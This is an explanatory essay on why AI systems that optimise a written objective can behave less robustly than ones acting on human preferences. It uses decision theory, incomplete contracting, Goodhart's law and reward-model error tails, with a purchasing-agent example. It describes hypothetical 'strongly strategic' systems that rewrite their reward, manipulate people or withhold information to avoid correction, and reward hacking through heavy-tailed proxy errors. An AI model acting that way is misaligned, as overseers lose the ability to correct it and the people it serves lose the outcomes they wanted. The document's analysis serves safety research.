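# Stated objectives and human preferences: why AI that optimises an objective function can behave less robustly

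## Stated objectives, preferences and what counts as robust

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually pursues a mathematical objective written by its designers, such as a score to maximise or a penalty to minimise. This objective is a substitute for what the designers or their customers want, and it often leaves out part of it. Some AI researchers argue that acting on this substitute is less robust than acting on the underlying preferences. An omission that is fairly harmless at first can become very harmful when the system searches more thoroughly, conditions change, or other people and machines start reacting to it.

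The field uses this argument's key terms loosely. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) treats "utility function", "reward function" and "objective function" as interchangeable. That suits his purpose, but this argument depends on distinguishing them.

### A purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses a software agent to buy a small metal part and tells the agent to minimise price. The manufacturer is the principal, meaning the person or organisation the system acts for. Besides price, it cares about delivery dates, because a late part stops the assembly line, and about staying on good terms with suppliers it may need in a shortage. Its true preferences are how it would rank outcomes given everything it cares about, including whatever nobody thought to write down.

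The instruction to minimise price is the stated objective, meaning the function, score or instruction that the system receives. Price is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted, which here is a cheap and dependable supply of parts.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the stated objective is a reward. The system receives a number at each step and learns to make the sum of those numbers large. The manufacturer might reward its agent with one point for every euro saved on an order. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out a limitation of adding up rewards step by step. Each reward can depend only on what the description of the current state contains, so the sum cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the designers include the relevant history in that description. The manufacturer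 would have such a wish if it had promised a supplier next quarter's order.

"Preference" also has several meanings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three: a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. Only the last fits the phrase "true preferences". A purchasing manager who hurriedly accepts the cheapest quote late on a Friday has shown a disposition to choose it, but may well judge on Monday that it was the wrong choice.

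### How preferences become a function

A preference ordering ranks options by comparing them two at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that the ranking must meet before numbers can represent it. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the principal finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, these two conditions guarantee that an ordinal utility function exists, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2 and 3 would represent a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 900.

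Decisions under risk need more than that, because it starts to matter how much better one outcome is than another. Gambles supply the measure. Say the manufacturer ranks a part that arrives on time above a part that arrives a week late, and both above a part that never arrives. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then ask the purchasing manager what chance of on-time delivery, with no delivery otherwise, would be exactly as good as a certain delay of one week. If the answer is three quarters, the week's delay has a utility of 3/4. The expected utility of any gamble is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

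EU(L) = Σ p(k) · u(k)

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved under what conditions this procedure works for all gambles at once. They added two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if an outcome ranks between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as that outcome. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them. A principal's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the principal always ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so if u fits, a·u + b also fits for any positive a and any b.

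The theorem derives a utility function from preferences, so a manufacturer with coherent preferences already has one, in the sense that a perfect description of its preferences would take that form. Nobody has to know the function or calculate with it. The price instruction is a different function, written to stand in for the manufacturer's true one. The dispute is about how much the two differ, not about whether people, like machines, have a function.

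Real preferences meet the four conditions only roughly. The best-known violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two decisions differ only in the remaining 66% of cases, which pay $2,400 in the first decision and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. This combination of preferences therefore violates independence, and no utility function over these sums of money can represent it.

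Completeness may also fail. Goodman takes up an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang that also applies to the manufacturer. Suppose the manufacturer compares a cheap new supplier with a partner of twenty years and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, taking one cent off the new supplier's price would decide the choice, but often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". Numerical scores can't represent this relation, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Goodman concludes that no objective function can represent choices of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more mildly that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences, and they cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in practice. The milder conclusion seems safer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists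 ask only that a person could fill the gaps without contradiction, in which case a whole family of utility functions fits the preferences rather than just one. So an objective that ranks the two suppliers adds a preference that the manufacturer never formed.

### Russell's critique of the standard model

Much of the case against stated objectives comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes a "standard model" in which people define the objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. AI shares this model with control theory, statistics, operations research and economics. Russell traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given, to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

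Russell objects that AI researchers took a definition of intelligence that is sensible for humans and applied it to machines. A person who pursues their own objectives is pursuing the right ones by definition. A machine has whatever objectives somebody put into it, while the preferences that matter are, in Russell's words, "in us, and not in the machines". He sees very little chance of specifying those preferences completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a simulated Go board. A capable machine with a fixed objective would then pursue any errors in that objective along with the rest, and might try to stop anyone from interfering.

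*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* keeps maximisation. The first of the three design principles it restates gives the machine the sole objective of maximising the realisation of human preferences, and the second makes the machine uncertain about what those preferences are. The standard model still applies as a special case, for tasks in which people can write down everything relevant. The central empirical question is therefore how many real tasks are like that.

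Russell's main example from deployed technology is weaker than the reasoning around it. He writes that algorithms that choose social media content to maximise clicks will learn to make users more predictable. His support for this is a 2019 magazine article he co-wrote. He also claims that uncertainty about the objective makes machines "more robust" without saying what robustness consists of.

### Three meanings of acting on preferences

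The other side of the comparison, behaviour driven by preferences, has at least three readings.

When a person acts for themselves, as when the manufacturer's own purchasing manager does the buying, they have all their preferences to act on but can still act against them through haste or miscalculation. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses. The player made a move that led to defeat, and an observer who assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

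Alternatively, a machine might maximise the true utility function itself. Nobody has built such a machine, since nobody can write the function down. It still serves as a benchmark because, for a fixed set of options and beliefs about them, no choice has a higher expected true utility than the one it makes.

Engineers can attempt only the third reading, in which a machine infers preferences from what people say and do, and acts on them. A common method assumes that a person picks option c with a probability proportional to exp(β · EU(c)), where EU(c) is the option's expected utility. When β is zero, the choices are random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best option. The machine then looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their best option in systematic ways, which random noise does not capture,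 so the inferred preferences can be wrong in a consistent direction.

This reading dominates research. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample leans that way because they drew it from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training systems on human preference judgements. Even so, it shows how often researchers replace values with preferences before replacing preferences with a model of them.

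Once engineers freeze that model and train a system to score well on it, the inferred preferences become a stated objective again, with errors of their own. Uncertainty alone does not prevent this. Russell notes that a machine that can learn nothing further may average over the objectives it considers possible and maximise the result, exactly as if it had a single fixed objective. Uncertainty changes the machine's behaviour only when it can still get new evidence about people's wishes, which is the situation Russell models as an "assistance game".

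### Three kinds of robustness

Here, behaviour is robust if it remains good by the principal's true preferences when something changes. The changes that matter for the argument are greater optimisation pressure (how strongly search or training selects for a high score), new circumstances, and responses from other agents.

Invented figures for the purchasing agent show how these differ. Suppose each late part costs the manufacturer €20 in idle machinery, the manufacturer cares only about average cost at this scale, and it has equally good relations with all three suppliers.

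| Supplier | Price per part | Chance of late delivery | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | €10.00 | 2% | €10.40 |
| Birch | €9.00 | 5% | €10.00 |
| Corran | €7.00 | 40% | €15.00 |

If the agent collects quotes only from Ashby and Birch, it buys from Birch, and the manufacturer could not have done better. If it searches more widely, it finds Corran, improves its score by €2 and leaves the manufacturer €5 worse off per part. The two cases have the same objective and the same market, and differ only in optimisation pressure.

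With the two original suppliers, circumstances could change if a port strike raised Birch's chance of late delivery to 50%. Birch's average total cost would rise to €19, but the agent would keep buying there because Birch's price had not changed.

The last change comes from a supplier and needs no strike or wider search. Ashby works out that the order goes to the lowest quote, so it cuts its price to €8.50 and pays for the cut by giving up its spare stock. This raises its chance of late delivery to 30% and its average total cost to €14.50. The agent switches to Ashby. The agent's rule made it profitable for Ashby to create this bad option.

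A buyer who minimised average total cost would have chosen well all three times, staying with Birch in the first and third cases and moving to Ashby during the strike. But that buyer needs to know the chances of late delivery, and having the right preferences does not provide that information. Failures that come from false beliefs occur on both sides of the comparison, so they should not count against stated objectives in particular.

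### Games and equilibria

Ashby's price cut turns the purchase into a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that game theory applies when one agent's best action depends on what it expects others to do, and theirs depends on what they expect of it. Rasmusen (2005), in *The Rules of the Game*, shows where this stops applying, using a city with only two newspaper publishers. The publishers are in a game with each other when they set prices, since each knows that the other's price affects its sales. They are not in a game with their readers, because each reader ignores their own effect on the publisher. A manufacturer that buys a trivial share of a supplier's output is in much the same position as a reader, and has little reason to fear that suppliers will tailor their behaviour to its software.

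A best response is a strategy that does at least as well for a player as any other, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone's strategy is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing only their own. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* states the condition as an inequality. With s(i) for player i's strategy and s(−i) for everyone else's, it reads:

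u_i(s(i), s(−i)) ≥ u_i(s′(i), s(−i)) for every alternative s′(i)

When a machine buys on a principal's behalf, the u in this inequality could be either the machine's stated objective or the principal's true utility function. The stated objective predicts how the machine will play, while the true utility function measures how well the principal does as a result.

### The argument in five premises

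With these terms in place, the claim that stated objectives make for less robust behaviour can take the form of an argument.

- P1: The stated objective omits or misweights something that the principal cares about.
- P2: Training or search selects the system's behaviour for a high score on that objective.
- P3: Selection for a high score tends to find the places where the score and the principal's preferences part.
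- P4: Other agents who respond to the system make this worse.
- P5: Behaviour driven by preferences lacks the weakness.

P1 requires a difference that can affect choices. An objective that differs from the true utility function only in its zero point and unit is still correct, because it ranks every gamble the same way. An omission is also harmless if it never changes the choice among the available options. For example, if all suppliers delivered equally well and remained equally good partners, price would be enough to choose between them. Refuting P1 for a given task would require showing that the objective ranks the available options as the principal does, and would still do so if circumstances changed. Board games come close to meeting this test.

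P2 concerns the link between the score and the behaviour. It would fail for a system that only imitates past purchases, or one that stops at the first acceptable quote. It would also fail if systems trained on a score did not behave in ways that raise it. Evidence that a system was given an objective does not establish that it pursues that objective.

P3 describes the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. P3 would be false if the highest-scoring options were no more likely than the rest to have misleading scores. If Corran had been punctual as well as the cheapest supplier, the wider search would have helped the manufacturer. The damage from the strike doesn't depend on P3, because the search didn't select for a strike and the omission in the objective was enough to cause the damage.

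Evidence against P4 could come from settings where nobody notices the objective or has a reason to exploit it, or where others' responses favour the principal. For example, suppliers who know that the manufacturer's agent will switch suppliers to save a single cent may all quote lower prices, and the manufacturer could then earn more with the narrow instruction than with a faithful one.

The comparison depends on P5, because the first four premises, if true, show only that stated objectives fail under pressure, not that anything else fails less. For a machine that maximises the true utility function, P5 holds almost by definition as long as nobody responds to the machine. This is no longer guaranteed in a game, because what other players offer can depend on what the machine maximises. For people acting for themselves, and for machines that act on inferred preferences, P5 is an empirical claim.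 Experiments would refute it if they showed that, under the same three changes, such people or machines lose as much, by the principal's true preferences, as a system with a stated objective.

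## Why a written objective leaves things out

The first premise, P1, is that a stated objective omits or misweights something the principal cares about. For example, the purchasing agent's instruction to minimise price left out late deliveries. The agent's designers could add a penalty for lateness, and then a term for supplier relations. If a few such corrections completed the objective, P1 would be true only of careless first drafts. Economists and lawyers have studied a very similar problem for decades, because people who hire other people also have to write down what they want.

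### Contracts with gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compare a machine's reward function to a contract. They explain that the economist's ideal is a "complete contingent contract", an enforceable agreement that fixes what the hired person receives for every action in every state of the world. Under such a contract, the hired person would serve whoever hired them perfectly just by looking after their own pay.

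Real contracts are far from complete. For example, a contract might require a seller to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the stated terms don't include these exceptions.

Some reasons for such gaps are practical. People can't foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for the unlikely ones they do foresee may not be worth the effort. Other terms would be useless because no court could check whether they were met. The manufacturer can hold a supplier to a delivery date, but it can hardly prove in court that the supplier didn't try its best during a shortage. The parties also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide.

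Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in the design of rewards. Designers overlook circumstances and save engineering effort. Some of what they want can't be turned into a reward that current methods can learn from, much as some contract terms can't be verified. Designers also release systems intending to revise the reward later. The parallel is looser for contract gaps that arise because the parties hide information from each other, since designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their comparison gives good reasons to expect gaps, but it doesn't measure how often those gaps do harm.

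Making the measurable part of an objective more precise can even make the results worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, if the manufacturer has no way to reward good supplier relations, a weak reward for saving money may work better than a strong one.

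Another solution from economics is to sell the business to the person doing the work, who then bears all the consequences. The equivalent for a machine is a reward based on broader results, such as the factory's profit instead of the price of a part. A broader reward leaves out less, but profit is still a proxy if the owners care about anything else.

### How people fill the gaps

People work under incomplete contracts all the time without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. When people put it to work, a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot may knock it over. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention vases either.

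The worker treats the written terms as only part of the agreement, which also has implied terms that come from law, custom and a shared understanding of what the job is for. If she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. If she and her employer disagree about what the contract implies, a court can settle it. Both know this when they sign, which is partly why they accept an incomplete contract. A machine that has only the reward function lacks these implied terms, consequences and means of settling disputes.

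A penalty for broken vases would not solve the problem, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, the worker should probably let the vase break. If the patients hold the vase sacred, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and treat those actions as costly. They distinguish this from learning an individual's preferences, because norms emerge from how a group behaves. A machine that learned only what its principal wants could still miss those norms.

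### Weakly and strongly strategic systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest between a machine and people appears as soon as its stated reward differs from what they value, even though the machine, unlike a hired worker, has no goal except the one its designers chose. They call a system "weakly strategic" when it acts to do well by its stated reward even if people lose something they value as a result. A system can be weakly strategic without being hostile or understanding people. The box-carrying robot and the purchasing agent are both examples.

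A "strongly strategic" system would also act to protect its objective, by rewriting its reward function, altering its hardware or manipulating people. For example, a robot that predicts its designers will change its reward might withhold information from them to keep the current one. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered their advice on such systems speculative. P1 depends only on the weak kind. The strong kind matters more for plans to correct an objective later, because those plans work only if people can still change it.

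### Prompts as partial statements of intent

Many AI systems now receive their tasks as prompts, which are written instructions to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). A prompt is incomplete in the same way as a contract. But a language model has learned from text full of human customs and expectations, so it can fill in some implied terms that the box-carrying robot could not.

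*TestJack* (2026), a study of flaws in coding benchmarks, notes that people routinely omit requirements they expect any reader to infer, just as customers don't mention features they take for granted. The omission is harmless when the writer and the reader share the same background.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt doesn't state. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked whether three models also met the other half. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a prompt left a requirement out. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was highest for formatting requirements,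 at 70.7%, and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather, at 22.9%. Prompt writers are also most likely to forget these conditional requirements.

The models were also inconsistent at meeting requirements the prompt left out. When developers updated a model, accuracy dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. But stating many requirements at once also reduced accuracy. The models followed single requirements with 98.7% accuracy, but with 19 in one prompt, accuracy was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

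More recent tests still find large gaps, though they use harder cases. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 requests that looked simple but had unstated constraints, such as protecting someone's privacy. The models could discover these constraints by exploring a simulated environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

Omissions become more serious when a model can act. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and change files, on 69 kinds of software maintenance. They changed only the wording of each task's instruction. Some versions named the exact item to change, while others used phrases such as "the old one" that could refer to several items. When the agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs with an exact name,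 but in only 8.6% with the vaguest reference. They were also hardly more careful when more was at stake, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system.

Ji and colleagues switched off the confirmation steps that many users keep on, and their test environments lacked much of the context of a real workplace, so these figures are not accident rates. The agents differed widely in how often they asked for clarification. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of its runs in the open-source tool OpenCode. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of incomplete instructions, recommends that the software around a model let the model ask questions before any action that depends on an unresolved requirement.

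A vague prompt such as "Delete the old one" fits several objectives, and an agent can ask which one the user meant. A faulty score such as "Minimise price" is clear but wrong, so an agent that follows it has no ambiguity to ask about. The two problems can also occur together. *TestJack* suggests that coding agents may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check. If so, understanding the user better would not be enough to make agents meet such requirements.

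### A model of omitted attributes

None of this shows how much harm an omission does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with a mathematical model that has four parts:

- **Attributes.** A list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), describes the state of the world. Each number measures something the principal cares about, and the true utility U(s) rises whenever any of them rises. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
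- **A shared limit.** Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the limit binds, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another.
- **A proxy.** The principal gives the machine an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The proxy rises with each attribute it names.
- **Optimisation.** The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the limit allows, or keeps raising it indefinitely if it has no maximum.

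If this process settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have finished.

Whether this is bad for the principal depends on how low the floors are. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is very bad. The first is that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility at least u form a compact set, which here means that the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, for instance when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources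 it takes. The second condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy leaves the principal with a true utility of at most u, where u can be any value, however low, provided the floor is low enough for that u. Neither a better optimisation method nor a different choice of J attributes prevents this. If the first condition fails, this result is no longer guaranteed, and some incomplete proxies let the machine keep returning to states above a certain utility.

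The model assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, so the theorem would not apply if the cheapest suppliers were also the most dependable. The model also assumes that the machine keeps optimising a proxy that nobody changes.

### A worked example

An example with two attributes shows how the harm develops. Let x be the manufacturer's savings and y the dependability of its supply, both in arbitrary units. Suppliers can provide at most 10 units in total, so x + y ≤ 10. The manufacturer's true utility is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit of either attribute is worth less than the one before. The purchasing agent's proxy is x alone.

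| Savings x (the proxy) | Dependability y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At the start, suppliers provide only 4 of the 10 possible units, so the agent can raise savings from 2 to 8 without reducing dependability, and true utility doubles. After that, each further unit of savings reduces dependability by one unit. At this point, a small increase in dependability is already worth four times as much as an equal increase in savings, but the agent keeps raising savings because its proxy still rises. As savings rise from 8 to 9.9 and dependability falls from 2 to 0.1, the proxy rises by less than a quarter, and the manufacturer loses about twice as much utility as it had gained.

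Early improvement therefore does not show that the objective is safe. A manufacturer that tested the agent only up to (8, 2) would have seen savings and true utility rise together.

How bad the outcome gets depends on the floor on dependability. If a rule kept dependability from falling below 1, the agent would stop at (9, 1), where the manufacturer is still better off than at the start. The manufacturer ends up worse off only if the floor is below about 0.42, and the loss has no limit if there is no floor above zero.

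### Holding things fixed and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model can help. One is to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current value. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else changes. In the example, the agent would raise savings to 8 and stop, because it couldn't raise them further without reducing dependability. But designers would have to protect attributes they may never have thought of, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard to do reliably.

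The other change is to let the principal revise the proxy or switch the machine off at regular intervals, but this is not enough by itself. In the worst case, the machine could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the first review. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the machine is efficient, meaning that whatever it takes from unmentioned attributes goes into the ones it is pursuing. The principal then chooses as the proxy the attributes that currently matter most to it relative to the resources they use. Near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases true utility. At (8, 2), for example, the manufacturer would replace savings with dependability, and the machine would start moving back towards (5, 5), the best possible state,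 where true utility is 3.22. This works only if the machine does not change the world faster than the principal can react.

Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each review, the principal names only the attributes that matter most and least to it relative to the resources they use, and the machine holds the rest fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit.

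Revising an objective is much easier than writing a complete one in advance, because the principal only has to know what matters most at the moment. But the principal still has to notice when an attribute is falling and keep the power to intervene, which a strongly strategic system could take away.

### When the objective is almost right everywhere

There is a good reply to all this, which is that small errors in an objective should do only small damage. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove a precise version. In their model, a machine receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. It multiplies the weight of each later step by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, so the highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Suppose the stated utility is within ε of the true utility after every possible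 history of actions and observations. A machine that maximises the stated utility perfectly then loses at most

2ε/(1−γ)

compared with the best it could have done by the true utility.

If the error is at most ε per step, the machine's estimate of any plan's total value is off by at most ε/(1−γ). The machine may overestimate the plan it chooses by that amount and underestimate the best plan by the same amount. Since the chosen plan's estimated value is at least as high as the best plan's, its true value is at most 2ε/(1−γ) lower.

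The loss is at most a fraction 2ε of the highest possible total, whatever the discount factor γ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, for example, it is at most 2 out of a possible 100. This seriously challenges the argument against stated objectives, because the bound holds even for a machine that optimises perfectly, so more optimisation pressure can't push the loss above it. But the bound compares the machine with the best plan in the same environment, and other agents who adjust to the machine's objective can make that environment worse.

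But the reply holds only if the written objective is close to true utility everywhere, and it isn't when it omits an important attribute. In the worked example, true utility is 3.22 when savings and dependability are both 5. If savings stay at 5 while dependability approaches zero, true utility falls without limit. An objective that depends only on savings gives all of these states the same score, which can't be close to the true utility of every one.

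The same reasoning works on the scale from 0 to 1. If an omitted attribute can change the true utility of a step by D while everything in the objective stays the same, the objective assigns one number to both extremes and must be wrong by at least D/2 in one of them. So ε is at least D/2, and the guaranteed limit on the loss is at least D/(1−γ). With ε at its minimum, a D of 0.02 gives the harmless case above, where the loss is at most 2 out of 100. A D of 0.3 raises the limit to 30. If the omitted attribute can take a step from the best possible utility to the worst, the limit is 100, which is the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is useless.

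An objective that is right on average, or in every case the designers tested, does not meet the condition either, because a search for high scores tends to find the exceptions. Designers can make the condition easier to meet by limiting what the system can do, since the objective's errors about situations the system can't bring about don't affect its choices. For example, the manufacturer could let its agent buy only from suppliers with a proven delivery record. The instruction to minimise price would be as incomplete as before, but the agent could do much less damage by following it.

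## How searching for a high score finds the errors in the objective

An incomplete objective does little damage while the system considers only options that the objective ranks sensibly. According to P3, selecting for a high score tends to lead the system to options where the score is wrong. P3 matters only if P2 is also true, that is, if training or search selects behaviour for a high score.

The idea behind P3 comes from economics. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". For example, a government may notice that prices rise after the money supply grows, and then set a target for the money supply to control prices. Banks and their customers adjust to the target, and the old relationship may no longer hold.

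### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms that Goodhart's law covers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the option with the highest score probably has a favourable error too. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players by height alone.
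- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. A fairly low quote may come from an efficient supplier, but a quote below the cost of the raw metal probably comes from a fraudster.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Dependable suppliers may answer emails quickly, but a supplier that starts answering faster won't deliver any sooner.
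- **Adversarial.** Other agents game the proxy, as Ashby did when it cut its price and gave up its spare stock to win the order.

Only the adversarial variant needs other agents, so it belongs with P4.

### The best of 1,000 options

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose every option has a true value V and a proxy score S = V + E, where the error E is independent of V. Both V and E follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The purchasing agent picks the option with the highest score out of 1,000.

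The variances of V and E add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since V and E have equal variances, each accounts for half of any score on average, so the winner's true value is about 2.3 and its error is also about 2.3.

An option picked at random has an average error of zero, so the search did find errors, in line with P3. But the manufacturer still benefits from the search, because a random option also has an average true value of zero. It does worse only than it would have with a search by true value, which would have brought it 3.24. It will be disappointed if it expected 4.6.

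*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a designer who knows how large the errors tend to be can correct for them with Bayes' rule. If V has mean 0 and variance v, and E has mean 0 and variance e, the expected true value of an option with score s is

E[V | S = s] = s · v / (v + e)

The correction can change which option is chosen only when the proxy measures some options less accurately than others, because with equal error variances it shrinks every score by the same factor. For instance, an option with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while an option with a score of 4 and an error variance of 4 has an expected true value of 0.8. An agent that compares raw scores picks the second option, so an uncorrected search favours options that the proxy measures badly.

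### When large errors are less rare

The normal distribution has light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. Suppose the error instead has a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, while true value still follows the standard normal distribution.

| Options searched | Normal error: average winning score | Normal error: true value | Heavy-tailed error: median winning score | Heavy-tailed error: true value |
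|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 12 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 38 | about 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,200 | about 0.003 |

With normally distributed errors, a wider search keeps raising the true value of the chosen option. With heavy-tailed errors, the score rises much faster, but the true value falls back towards zero, the expected value of a random choice. The largest error among n options then grows roughly like √n, while the largest true value grows only like √(2 ln n). In a wide search, the option with the largest error therefore gets the highest score almost regardless of its true value.

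El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version applies. The table shows only the weak version, because its errors are independent of true value. An agent does worse than it would by choosing at random when large favourable errors come with low true value. Corran's price, for example, was very low, and so was the chance of a punctual delivery. The same was true in the omitted-attribute model, where the machine raised its score by using up things that the proxy left out.

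Heavy tails also threaten a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often train a reward model on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new policy π with the original policy π₀. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each output or action:

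KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, also changes the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof that the resulting divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard works when the reward model's errors have light tails, because loosening the penalty then lets the best policies reach any level of true utility. When the errors have heavy tails, some policies can score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than the original model.

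The tail in the table shows how this can happen. The original model produces an error above one million once in 10¹² outputs. Suppose a new policy does so once in 1,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 1,000, even though its divergence from the original is only about 0.02 and 99.9% of its outputs are no better than they were.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is evidence against this particular failure in the models they tested. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common in real-world applications.

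### Hackable proxies

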